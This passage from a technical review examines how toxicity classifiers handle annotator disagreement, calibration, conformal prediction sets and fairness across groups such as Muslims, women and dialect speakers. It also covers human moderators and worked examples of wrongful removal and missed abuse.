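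A site could instead label each calibration comment with one randomly drawn annotator vote. The conformal guarantee would then apply to the judgement of a randomly chosen annotator, but more prediction sets would contain both labels.

Calibration also depends on which label counts as correct. For comments that exactly six of ten annotators call toxic, a score of 0.6 matches the votes but is 0.4 too low for the majority label, which is always "toxic". *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites Baan and colleagues' argument that ECE is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because no single correct label exists. The paper still uses a version of ECE that compares scores with individually drawn labels, because this measures the overconfidence a user would experience.

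### Disputes, wrong labels and gaps in the training data

A classifier's output may fail to match a label because people dispute the comment, because the label is wrong or because the model doesn't know how to judge the comment. Asking ten more annotators would help to tell these apart:

| Cause | What ten more annotators would say | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| People dispute the comment | They would split as well | Deciding whose judgement the site should follow |
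| The label is wrong | Most would contradict it | Correcting the label |
| The model doesn't know | Most would confirm the label | More training comments of this kind |

Unequal uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data is unfair when developers could have collected more comments about the affected group and didn't. That group is then disadvantaged by a gap that more data would close.

Wrong labels are unfair if they fall mainly on one group, and they are hard to detect when calibration is measured against those same labels. Suppose annotators wrongly label 20% of the harmless comments in some dialect as toxic, and the classifier learns to give every harmless comment in that dialect a score of 0.2. Measured against the labels, its scores for these comments are perfectly calibrated, although each should be 0.

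Greater uncertainty about disputed comments correctly reflects the dispute, so it is not unfair in itself. Unfairness arises when a larger group of annotators always outvotes a smaller one on the same kind of comment. A classifier trained on the majority labels then becomes confident about judgements that the smaller group rejects.

Labels can be wrong by chance even if every annotator is careful. If 40% of the public would call a comment toxic, six or more of ten randomly chosen annotators will still do so 17% of the time. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) reports that most comments in Civil Comments had only four or six annotators.

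They also tested whether a few good labels can make up for many bad ones. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments and labelled another 878,620 with imperfect classifiers, which had stronger biases about identity groups. Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the human labels separated toxic from harmless comments best. But whichever method they used, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity received a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that didn't about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased classifier. Training on the human labels alone produced a classifier that was only slightly less biased, so much of the bias probably came from those labels or from the comments themselves.

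*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers evidence that many disagreements between annotators are real disputes rather than mistakes. It uses HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators also highlighted the words behind their decision. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the two annotators had highlighted substantially overlapping words. They seem to have noticed the same thing and judged it differently. However, the overlap doesn't rule out mistakes, because if a post contains one obvious slur, even careless annotators will highlight it.

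The same work trained models on majority labels, on the full distribution of votes and on each annotator's labels separately. None of these models became more accurate on the disputed posts, but one became better calibrated, in that its predictions for them were suitably uncertain. If the dispute is real, a model can achieve little more than this.

Close votes may also explain why abstention was slow to help two Civil Comments groups in Jones and colleagues' study. The problem disappeared when they removed comments that 50% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, and a different panel could easily change the labels on such comments. If the public is evenly divided on a comment, a second panel of ten has a 38% chance of casting fewer than five toxic votes, which would change the label from toxic to non-toxic.

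But the test cannot distinguish disputed labels from wrong ones, and Jones and colleagues give no figures for it. It also removes the toxic comments closest to the cutoff, which are probably the hardest to classify even when their labels are right. Their evidence of wrong labels is stronger for the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI. Of 20 examples they inspected from two groups where confident predictions seemed to fail, 17 had incorrect labels.

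### Dialect and the identity of annotators

Research on dialect first showed how labels can disadvantage a group of authors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that annotators had labelled tweets in African-American English offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on such labels were also up to twice as likely to call these tweets offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in. Some of the original labels were therefore probably wrong because annotators lacked context, and more training data labelled the same way would not fix that.

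Sap and others found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that annotators who were more conservative, or who agreed more with racist statements, were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The choice of annotators can therefore lead to both false alarms on a group's speech and missed abuse against that group.

*When the Majority Is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) proposes a model that uses information about each annotator to predict how that person would rate a text. The model also predicts which group the text targets, so a site could estimate how members of that group would judge it. For a comment that attacks Muslims, the relevant judgement might then be that of Muslims rather than that of the average annotator.

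This requires personal data that annotators may not want to give, and people with the same demographic traits can still disagree. Later work has made this disagreement clearer, especially for reclaimed slurs.

### Uncertainty by annotator group

Urbinati and colleagues asked whether models are less certain about some annotators' judgements than about others'. They tested 11 models on SBIC and CREHate, the two collections that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. Eight were classifiers downloaded at least 1,000 times in November 2024, and three were general language models (Mistral, Olmo and Bloom) that received instructions but no training for the task.

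For each annotator and text, they compare two Brier scores. The difference is the conformity delta:

δ = Brier score against the annotator's label − Brier score against the majority label

Suppose a model gives the mother's comment a 0.62 probability of being toxic, and the majority called it toxic. The Brier score is 0.38² = 0.144 for the label "toxic" and 0.62² = 0.384 for "non-toxic". δ is therefore zero for an annotator who called the comment toxic and 0.384 − 0.144 = 0.24 for one who disagreed. With two labels, a dissenting annotator's δ is always 2p − 1, where p is the model's probability for the majority label.

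In the formula used by Urbinati and colleagues, a δ of zero means that the annotator agrees with the majority, whatever the model predicts, though they interpret it as agreement between the model and the annotator. When the annotator and the majority disagree, δ is positive if the model agrees with the majority and negative if it agrees with the annotator.

They then count how many of a group's deltas are negative, zero and positive, and compare these shares with those for all annotators. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

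D = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the share of all deltas in category i, and Q(i) is the group's share. The table shows the range of this divergence across the models:

| Annotators | SBIC | CREHate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.00004 to 0.0010 | 0.0008 to 0.0023 |
| White women | 0.0001 to 0.0020 | 0.0006 to 0.0012 |
| Non-white men | 0.0034 to 0.0100 | 0.0003 to 0.0004 |
| Non-white women | 0.0005 to 0.0066 | 0.0015 to 0.0018 |

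The CREHate column leaves out Twitter-Roberta-Base because all five of its published CREHate figures are identical to the Refugees model's figures on SBIC. This is almost certainly a copying error.

Urbinati and colleagues conclude that most models are least uncertain about content that men annotated and most uncertain about content that non-white people annotated. In SBIC, the divergence is higher for non-white annotators with nearly every model. But in CREHate, which has far more labels per message, it is lowest for non-white men with all ten remaining models, and lower for white women than for white men with nine of the ten. Only the result for non-white women is fairly consistent across the two collections.

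The models' accuracy shows a different pattern. Urbinati and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful messages a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a message hateful. In 15 of 22 comparisons, the models predicted women's labels better than men's. Urbinati and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy hides a bias that can be seen in the models' uncertainty.

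That argument is weak because the divergence hardly measures uncertainty. Counting only whether δ is negative, zero or positive discards the model's confidence, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect. The divergence also has no direction. In SBIC, 4.9% of labels differ from the majority's. If the model sided with dissenters equally often in every group, a typical divergence of 0.0045 could mean that a group dissents about 7% of the time or only about 3%. The difference is small in either case.

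If white annotators supplied most of the labels in SBIC, they would largely determine the overall distribution, so their divergence from it would be low almost by definition.

Urbinati and colleagues describe the method as conformal prediction, but it has no coverage target and produces no prediction sets, so their results don't show whether coverage is lower for non-white annotators' judgements.

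They also state that the models' F1 scores and average deltas are not correlated, based on t-tests with p-values of 0.14 and 0.11. But a t-test compares averages and doesn't test for correlation. In their published figures, excluding the copied row, the correlation is about 0.4 on SBIC and 0.6 on CREHate. With so few models, even 0.6 is barely distinguishable from chance, but a positive correlation makes sense because a more accurate model agrees with the majority more often, which makes the deltas of dissenting annotators positive.

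In a second analysis, Urbinati and colleagues used a program to sort the annotators into four clusters by the distribution of their deltas. They considered a model less fair if the clusters differed in gender and ethnicity. Mistral did comparatively well, while MuRIL, a model fine-tuned on abusive English text, did worst despite having the lowest average delta. But an annotator's deltas depend heavily on how often they disagree with the majority, so the clusters may reflect differences between annotators more than any bias in the model.

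The most direct evidence of group differences is in the paper's appendix. Annotators generally agreed more with members of their own demographic group than with those of other groups, so majority labels will tend to reflect the judgement of whichever group supplied the most annotators.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) studies the same question with a method closer to ordinary conformal prediction. The method uses a held-out calibration sample to compute a nonconformity score for each combination of model, annotator and text, and it can group annotators.

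### Predicting how much annotators will disagree

A site could also treat disagreement as something to predict. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, define the disagreement about a comment as

d = 1 − 2 × |share of toxic votes − 0.5|

Disagreement is 0 if the annotators are unanimous, 1 if they are evenly divided and 0.8 if they split six to four. Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained DistilBERT to predict both toxicity and disagreement. They used only the comments in Civil Comments with at least ten annotators, about 388,000 of nearly two million. Their system works as follows:

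1. Build a conformal prediction set for the comment's label, with a target of 90% coverage.
2. For each calibration comment, compute the absolute difference between predicted and actual disagreement.
3. Find the value q that about 90% of these differences don't exceed.
4. For a new comment, form the interval from the predicted disagreement minus q to the predicted disagreement plus q.
5. Send the comment to a moderator if its prediction set contains both labels or the top of its interval exceeds a limit that the moderators have chosen.

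If the model predicts a disagreement of 0.5 for the mother's comment and q is 0.32, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.82. With a limit of 0.8, the comment goes to a moderator even if its prediction set is {toxic}.

This method's intervals contain the true disagreement about 90% of the time, but they are wide, covering about 0.63 of a scale from 0 to 1. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the limit to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, the system also flagged about 56% of the others. A more elaborate method caught 95% of the ambiguous comments and flagged 43% of the others, but its intervals contained the true disagreement only 79% of the time.

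Whether a prediction set contained both labels correlated only weakly with annotators' disagreement (about 0.28). Predicting disagreement as well therefore gives moderators information that the sets lack, but it barely improved the toxicity classifier, raising its F1 score from 71.6% to at most 72.5%.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues report no results by demographic group. Their disagreement measure also can't show whether annotators split along group lines, because a six-to-four split scores 0.8 whether the four dissenters have nothing in common or are all Black women. Of the comments they used, 38.5% were toxic, compared with 8% in the full dataset, so the system may perform differently in an ordinary comment section.

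### Reclaimed slurs

Posts containing reclaimed slurs are hard to give a single correct label, because a slur's meaning depends on who uses it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur for gay men). Six to nine people from the communities concerned judged the posts for each slur.

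The annotators considered every post twice. They said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and then if the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared the share who answered yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity, which is separate from its toxicity score. The first two columns of figures show how often annotators said yes, and the last two show the average gap between their share and Perspective's score:

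| Slur | Would report, author in the group | Would report, author outside it | Gap, author in the group | Gap, author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective gives a post the same score regardless of who wrote it. For posts containing the n-word, its scores are much closer to what annotators would want if the author were not Black than if the author were Black. It scored every such post at 0.40 or higher, so a Black user's joke to a friend could look like a likely attack.

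Some large errors came from missing context. One post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once used the British slang word for cigarettes. Perspective scored it 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if its author belonged to the group.

The small gap of 0.14 doesn't mean that Perspective can tell hateful uses of the n-word from harmless ones. With six annotators, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.16 if each had a 54% probability of saying yes to every post. The annotators also agreed no more than expected by chance about which of these posts to report if the author was not Black. Perspective may have given most of the posts a score near the annotators' average.

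Agreement was low even though all the annotators belonged to the relevant communities. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.17 and 0.20 for posts by group members and between −0.06 and 0.25 for posts by outsiders. Taking the majority label from the targeted group instead of from annotators in general would therefore not produce a reliable label for these posts.

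The 21 annotators came from networks for people in AI research, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that these annotators represent their communities. The study also compares Perspective's estimate of an identity attack with annotators' wish to report hate speech, which is a related but different judgement. Its evidence that group members disagree, and that who wrote a comment affects their judgement, is stronger than its evidence for the exact size of Perspective's errors.

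## What do human moderators do with uncertainty estimates?

There appears to be no published experiment on how working moderators use prediction sets or uncertainty scores for toxic comments. The evidence comes from simulations that assume perfect moderators, and from experiments in which paid participants classified photos, biographies and voice recordings. In those experiments, prediction sets with equal coverage across groups helped participants more with some groups than with others. That finding doesn't carry over directly to moderation, where a set containing both "toxic" and "non-toxic" often determines who judges a comment rather than how they judge it.

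### Choosing what moderators read

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments a day and its moderators can read 200 of them. If the classifier is right about 96.3% of comments, it makes 370 mistakes, and the site wants as many of those as possible among the 200. Kivlichan and colleagues call the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong the review efficiency. If it is 50%, moderators correct 100 mistakes and accuracy rises to 97.3%. In general,

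accuracy with review = accuracy alone + α × review efficiency

where α is the share of comments that moderators read. Efficiency has to fall eventually as α grows. If the moderators read 1,000 comments, it cannot exceed 37%, because there are only 370 mistakes to find.

Accuracy is a poor measure when toxic comments are rare. Kivlichan and colleagues count only 2.5% of Civil Comments as toxic, probably because they use a stricter cutoff than usual. A program that labeled every comment harmless would be 97.5% accurate, better than their ordinary BERT classifier at 96.3%. They therefore prefer the collaborative AUC, a single number for how well the classifier and moderators together separate toxic from harmless comments across all decision thresholds. The moderators correct the same reviewed comments at every threshold.

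The classifiers were trained on Wikipedia discussions from 2004 to 2015 and tested on both Wikipedia and Civil Comments, which stood in for a site whose comments differ from the training data. Ordinary BERT scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one 97% of the time on Wikipedia but only 78% on Civil Comments.

They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty: ordinary BERT, BERT run ten times with random parts switched off, an average of ten copies, a version with a final layer designed to give better uncertainty estimates, and an ensemble of that version. They trained each with the usual loss and with focal loss, which gives less weight to comments that are easy to classify. The simulated moderators read between 0.1% and 20% of comments.

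On both datasets, sending moderators the most uncertain comments gave a higher collaborative AUC than sending them the most toxic ones. On Wikipedia, this switch helped more than any change to the model. Kivlichan and colleagues report gains of more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency and about 0.01 in collaborative AUC. For the site with 200 reviews a day, a 30-point gain would mean correcting 60 more mistakes a day.

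On Civil Comments with the usual loss, however, the toxicity rule became more efficient than the uncertainty rule once moderators read about 2% of comments. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's many false alarms, which moderators find by reading the highest-scoring comments. This matters for mention groups because the uncertainty rule leaves confident false alarms uncorrected, such as a score of 0.95 for a harmless comment about Muslims.

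Better-calibrated classifiers didn't always work better with moderators either. On Civil Comments, the average of ten copies trained with focal loss had the worst ECE of the ten classifiers, about 0.20, but the best collaborative AUC. Collaboration, like abstention, depends on how the scores rank the comments.

Kivlichan and colleagues report no results by demographic group, but they warn that a classifier can be confidently wrong about comments that use reclaimed words or a dialect, in which case the uncertainty rule would not send those comments to a moderator.

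### Moderators who make mistakes

All these gains assume that moderators are always right. If they are right about a share h of the comments they read, the gain in accuracy becomes

α × (review efficiency − (1 − h))

Human review helps only if moderators make fewer mistakes than the classifier on the comments it sends them. For example, if the classifier is wrong about 25% of those comments and moderators are wrong about 30%, review makes the result worse.

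The classifier's and the moderators' error rates can both differ by group. Moderators who don't know a dialect may be worse than the classifier at judging comments written in it, even if they are better overall. To know whether review helps a group, a site therefore has to measure both the moderators' and the classifier's mistakes on that group's comments.

Another approach is learning to defer, in which software sends each case to either the model or a person, whichever is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* adds a prediction set to that choice, so the software can also flag cases where the better option is uncertain. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* allows for several experts whose knowledge and biases differ. A site could use such a method to send comments in a dialect to moderators who speak it, but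 it would need enough past decisions from each moderator to train the software.

### An experiment with 600 people

The main evidence on fairness comes from Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. They recruited 600 people online for three tasks:

| Task | Possible answers | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Name the occupation of a person in a photo shown for one second | 20 | Younger, middle-aged, older, unknown age |
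| Name the occupation described in a short biography | 10 | Women, men |
| Name the emotion in a voice recording | 8 | Women, men |

The groups are those of the people shown, described or recorded in the items, so they resemble mention groups more than annotator groups. Each task had 200 participants, divided evenly among four conditions. In one condition, participants had no help. In the other three, they saw a prediction set with each item and were told its expected coverage, about 90%. The sets came from split conformal prediction with one threshold (marginal coverage), from the same method with a separate threshold for each group (equal coverage), or from a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size. After 20 practice items, each participant answered 50 questions and learned the correct answer after each one, for a total of 30,000 answers across all tasks.

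Cresswell and colleagues then asked whether the sets helped equally with every group. For each group, they divided the odds of a correct answer with prediction sets by the odds without them, using a statistical model that adjusts for item difficulty and repeated answers by the same person. With equal coverage, this odds ratio was 1.37 for photos of younger people and 0.91 for photos of older people. The disparity is the highest ratio divided by the lowest, here 1.51, and would be 1 if the sets helped equally with every group.

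| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest gap in average set size (labels) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Fixed average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Photos | Marginal coverage | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Fixed average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Marginal coverage | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
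| Recordings | Fixed average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Recordings | Marginal coverage | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

On all three tasks, sets with equal coverage produced a larger disparity than sets with marginal coverage. The proposed explanation is that equal coverage enlarges the sets for groups the model finds harder to classify and shrinks those for easier groups. A set with two occupations narrows the choice much more than a set with eight, so people improve most on the groups the model already classifies well.

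The photo results fit this explanation. The model was most accurate on photos of younger people, and participants improved most on those photos. On photos of older people and people of unknown age, participants with equal-coverage sets did slightly worse than participants with no help, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photos showed older people, so each condition probably had about 160 answers about them.

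The disparity compares the most helped group with the least helped, so chance also pushes it above 1. This affects every condition, so it doesn't explain why equal coverage did worse than marginal coverage. Still, if the two were equally fair, equal coverage would do worse on all three tasks by chance one time in eight.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set sizes instead, or giving each group a single-label set equally often. They found that disparity went along with gaps in set size but not with gaps in coverage. However, they designed no condition to give every group the same average size, so the recommendation rests on a correlation across nine combinations of task and method. Set size also can't be the only cause of the disparity. For the biographies, the sets for women and men differed by only 0.01 labels with a fixed overall average, yet the disparity was as large as with equal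 coverage.

### Language models in place of participants

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with language models as the decision-makers. The models received the item, the prediction set and its stated coverage, then chose an answer. This made it cheap to test more methods, since one run of 60,000 answers cost about a dollar, whereas Cresswell and colleagues had paid their participants £1,500.

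| Task | People, marginal coverage | People, equal coverage | Language models, marginal coverage | Language models, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Recordings | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.79 |

Equal coverage again gave the larger disparity on each task, but the sizes of the effects differ greatly. The language model showed almost no difference between the two methods on the biographies, and a much larger difference than people did on the recordings. Language models may be useful for finding methods worth testing on people, but these results don't support using them to predict how large an effect will be.

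Liu and colleagues also added a task on predicting income and three more ways to build the sets. On all four tasks, methods with smaller gaps in set size tended to have less disparity, while those with smaller coverage gaps tended to have more. Each trend is based on only five methods. The study isn't fully independent of the original, since Cresswell and Belbahri worked on both.

They advise against separate thresholds for demographic groups. They favour label-clustered conformal prediction, which clusters labels of similar difficulty and gives each cluster one threshold for all demographic groups. On the recordings and the income task, this method produced much less disparity than one that directly limits the size of the prediction sets, and it also helped the language models more.

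Label clustering offers nothing new for toxicity classification, which has only two labels. They can form one cluster, which is ordinary split conformal prediction, or two, which is the class-conditional method that Vovk tested on spam. The advice for a comment section is therefore to set one threshold for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic", and to use them for every mention group.

### With two labels, set size means referral

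Even the large sets in the experiments ruled out some answers, but a set that contains both "toxic" and "non-toxic" rules out none. If a site acts on single-label sets automatically and refers the rest to moderators, the moderators learn from the sets they see only that the method is uncertain. Those sets can't help them more with one group than with another, so the mechanism that Cresswell and colleagues describe doesn't apply in the same way.

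Tasar (2025) studies this two-label case in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*. If no set is empty, the average set size is one plus the share of cases whose set contains both labels. These cases are referred to a person, so groups with equal average set sizes have the same share of their cases referred.

Tasar compared one threshold with separate thresholds for each group on six tabular datasets about income, credit, reoffending and marketing. Separate thresholds widened the referral gap on all six, including from 6 to 25 percentage points on German credit data. The coverage gap narrowed on only two datasets and widened on three, partly because small calibration samples made coverage in each group unstable. A site with few labelled comments could therefore make referral less equal by using separate thresholds, without making coverage more equal.

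Tasar's headline figures make the trade-off from using separate thresholds look better than it was on most datasets. The headline average for the coverage gap is 3.2 points with one threshold and 2.3 with separate ones, but the six published results average 2.4 and 2.2. The headline averages may give some datasets more weight than others. The referral gap more than doubled with separate thresholds by either calculation.

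The reviewers in this study were simulated and equally accurate for every group, so Tasar could not test whether referral makes final decisions fairer.

### Equal coverage or equal referral?

Both standards can hold at once if the groups are equally easy to classify. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that the standards generally conflict otherwise. Suppose Groups A and B are equally large, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of the comments in A and 75% of those in B, but its scores don't indicate which decisions are wrong. To reach 90% coverage in both groups, every comment in A can get a single label, but 60% of the comments in B need both labels. The average set size is then 1.0 in A and 1.6 in B.

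To make the sizes equal without adding work, the site could refer 30% of each group's comments, for an average size of 1.3. Coverage would then be 93% in A and 82.5% in B. Gao and colleagues give a lower limit for the gap:

coverage gap ≥ κ_A × (λ − λ_A) + κ_B × (λ_B − λ)

Here λ_A and λ_B are the average sizes needed for equal coverage, λ is the common size, and κ is the smallest change in a group's coverage per label added to the average size. In the example, adding the second label raises coverage only when the first was wrong, so κ is 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B. The limit is 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.105, which equals the gap of 10.5 points. With equal set sizes, the sets are therefore no longer guaranteed to contain the correct label equally often for each group.

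The formula doesn't settle which standard leads to fairer decisions. That depends on the moderators. Suppose they are right about 90% of the comments from Group A, and either 90% or 70% of those from Group B. The final accuracy, counting both automatic and human decisions, would be as follows:

| Policy | Comments referred (A, B) | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B, good moderators | Accuracy in B, poor moderators |
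|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0%, 0% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Equal set size | 30%, 30% | 90% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| Equal coverage | 0%, 60% | 90% | 84% | 72% |

With good moderators, equal coverage narrows the accuracy gap from 15 points to 6, while equal set size narrows it only to 10.5. The human experiments found the opposite, because there extra uncertainty about Group B meant a less useful hint, whereas here it means more comments go to a better decision-maker. With poor moderators, both policies widen the gap, equal coverage more so. The policies start to widen the gap when moderators' accuracy falls below 75%, which is the classifier's accuracy on the comments it refers.

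The experimental finding applies more directly if moderators decide every comment and see the classifier's set as advice. With equal coverage, they would get a definite suggestion for every comment in Group A but only 40% of those in Group B. A quarter of the definite suggestions for Group B would be wrong, so it isn't obvious that more of them would help.

Comparing overall referral rates can mislead as well. Suppose 80% of the comments that mention women are about sport and 20% about politics, while for comments that mention Muslims the shares are reversed. The site refers the following shares to moderators:

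| Comments that mention | Sport | Politics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Muslims | 5% | 40% | 33% |

Comments that mention Muslims are referred less often on each topic but more often overall. If the site referred fewer of them to equalise the overall rates, it would widen the gaps within both topics.

In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many such reversals in real data, including the biographies. Equal coverage can hide differences in the same way. Coverage for women and men differed by 16 points in one occupation, even with a separate threshold for each gender. Adjusting the nonconformity scores within occupations reduced the largest gap to 9 points and kept the guarantee for each gender. A site could check topics in this way if it has enough labelled comments about each group on each topic.

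*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the human experiments as evidence that equal coverage can increase disparity and that prediction sets need other standards of fairness. It uses counterfactual fairness, under which a result is fair if it would stay the same had the person belonged to a different group. For mention groups, a rough equivalent would be to replace "Muslim" with "Christian" in a comment and see whether the prediction set changes. This would show how the classifier reacts to identity words, but not whether moderators judge the two comments equally well.

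The reviewer may also be a language model. Language models reportedly now handle half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people. The accuracy calculation is the same, except that the language model's error rate replaces the moderators'. If the language model misreads the same dialect or reclaimed slurs as the classifier, sending it more of a group's comments will correct few of the classifier's mistakes.

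## What does unequal uncertainty do to the people being moderated?

Unreliable uncertainty estimates hurt authors mostly through wrongful removals and delays, and the people a comment attacks through missed abuse.

### Removal, exposure and delay

| The classifier's failure | What the site does | Cost to the author | Cost to the person mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that a harmless comment is toxic | Removes it without review | Loses the comment | Sees less ordinary conversation about their group |
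| Confident that abuse is harmless | Publishes it without review | None | Has to read it, or live with others reading it |
| Unsure about a harmless comment | Queues it for a moderator | Waits, and may still lose the comment | Little |
| Unsure about abuse | Queues it for a moderator | Waits | None if the site hides queued comments, exposure if it doesn't |

Moderation errors can affect the same person as both an author and a target. The site might remove the Muslim mother's comment about the idiotic article, while the classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.05 to another reader's reply that her kind should leave the country.

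Removing abuse later does not fully repair the harm. Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020), in *Drawing from justice theories to support targets of online harassment*, surveyed 573 people in the United States about how sites should respond to harassment. Respondents wanted sites to ban offenders and remove content, but they also wanted apologies, which adjusting a classifier's threshold cannot provide.

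Delay is easier to overlook, because most statistics count a comment that appears six hours late as published, even though the discussion under a news story may be over by then. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of platforms' reports to the EU, finds that automated moderation is associated with faster enforcement and manual moderation with longer delays. This is only a correlation, and platforms may give human moderators the harder cases, but it suggests that a group whose comments are sent to manual review more often will wait longer.

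### One day's queue

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments in a day. Of these, 8,000 mention women, 2,000 mention Muslims and none mention both. The toxic shares are 15% and 25%, close to those in the *WILDS* test set. The site uses the same thresholds as before, 0.9 for removal and 0.1 for publication. The other rates are invented:

| Comments | Removed automatically | Sent to review | Published automatically |
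|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 harmless, mention women | 0.5% (34) | 10% (680) | 89.5% (6,086) |
| 1,200 toxic, mention women | 50% (600) | 40% (480) | 10% (120) |
| 1,500 harmless, mention Muslims | 4% (60) | 30% (450) | 66% (990) |
| 500 toxic, mention Muslims | 40% (200) | 40% (200) | 20% (100) |

If moderators judge 90% of the comments in each group correctly, the day ends like this:

| | Mention women | Mention Muslims |
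|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments removed automatically | 34 | 60 |
| Harmless comments removed by moderators | 68 | 45 |
| **All wrongful removals** | 102 (1.5% of harmless comments) | 105 (7.0%) |
| Abuse published automatically | 120 | 100 |
| Abuse published by moderators | 48 | 20 |
| **All missed abuse** | 168 (14% of toxic comments) | 120 (24%) |
| **Comments sent to review** | 1,160 (14.5% of all comments) | 650 (32.5%) |

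The site gets 95% of its decisions right, and it wrongly removes almost as many harmless comments about one group as the other. But four times as many comments mention women as mention Muslims, so a harmless comment about Muslims is nearly five times as likely to be removed. No one reads most of the wrongly removed comments about Muslims before they are taken down.

Poor calibration explains part of this. Of the 260 comments about Muslims that the site removes automatically, 60 (23%) are harmless, compared with 5% of the removed comments about women. With calibrated scores, the share for comments about Muslims could not exceed 10%, because at least 90% of comments scored 0.9 or above would be toxic.

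Calibration does not similarly limit the share of abuse that the site misses. Of the automatically published comments about Muslims, 9% are toxic, which is consistent with calibrated scores of 0.1 or below. Yet these toxic comments make up a fifth of all toxic comments about Muslims. A site could therefore calibrate its scores and still leave Muslims more exposed to abuse than women.

Limited review capacity adds another inequality. If moderators can read only 1,200 of the 1,810 queued comments that day and take them in random order, roughly 390 comments about women (5% of all comments about women) and 220 about Muslims (11%) wait until the next day. The platform can hide queued comments, which delays the people who wrote the 1,130 harmless ones, or leave them visible, which exposes the targets of the 680 toxic ones until moderators review them.

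The site could also send moderators every comment about Muslims that it now removes automatically. If moderators were still 90% accurate, wrongful removals in the group would fall from 105 to 51, which would help commenters. But missed abuse would rise from 120 to 140, leaving its targets slightly worse off, and everyone would wait longer because moderators would read 910 of the 2,000 comments instead of 650. Moderators would probably be more than 90% accurate on blatant abuse, so the increase in missed abuse might be smaller.

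### Harmless comments with near-certain scores

Wrongful removal without review depends on the top end of the score range, where average calibration errors are a poor guide. Surana counted how many harmless comments each classifier scored above 0.99, a level at which almost any site would act automatically. The published figures are percentages, but the numbers of comments can be worked out from them:

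| Harmless comments that mention | Number | Above 0.99, standard training | Above 0.99, reweighted | Above 0.99, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | about 182 | 0 | 7 (3.8%) | 6 (3.3%) |
| Muslims | 202 | 0 | 5 (2.5%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| Gay or lesbian people | 94 | 0 | 4 (4.3%) | 2 (2.1%) |

The 4.3% for comments about gay or lesbian people is therefore four comments. A true rate from about 1% to 10% could easily produce that count, so the reweighted classifier could remove between roughly 100 and 1,000 of every 10,000 harmless comments. A true rate of almost 4% could still produce a count of zero. Even the direction of the change is uncertain for this group alone. If both classifiers were equally prone to extreme scores, four comments on which they differed would all differ in the same direction one time in eight.

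The evidence is much stronger when the three groups are combined. Reweighting produced 16 extreme scores, while standard training produced none. Chance variation among the sampled comments can't plausibly explain that difference, even if a few comments mention two groups and are counted twice.

Reweighting also lowered the average score of harmless comments about gay or lesbian people from 0.167 to 0.076. Most of these comments probably became less likely to be sent for review, while a few became almost certain to be removed. The method seems to have replaced a small harm to many commenters with a large harm to a few. In one of Surana's examples, the score of a comment stating that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people rose from 0.68, which would have sent it to a moderator, to 0.99.

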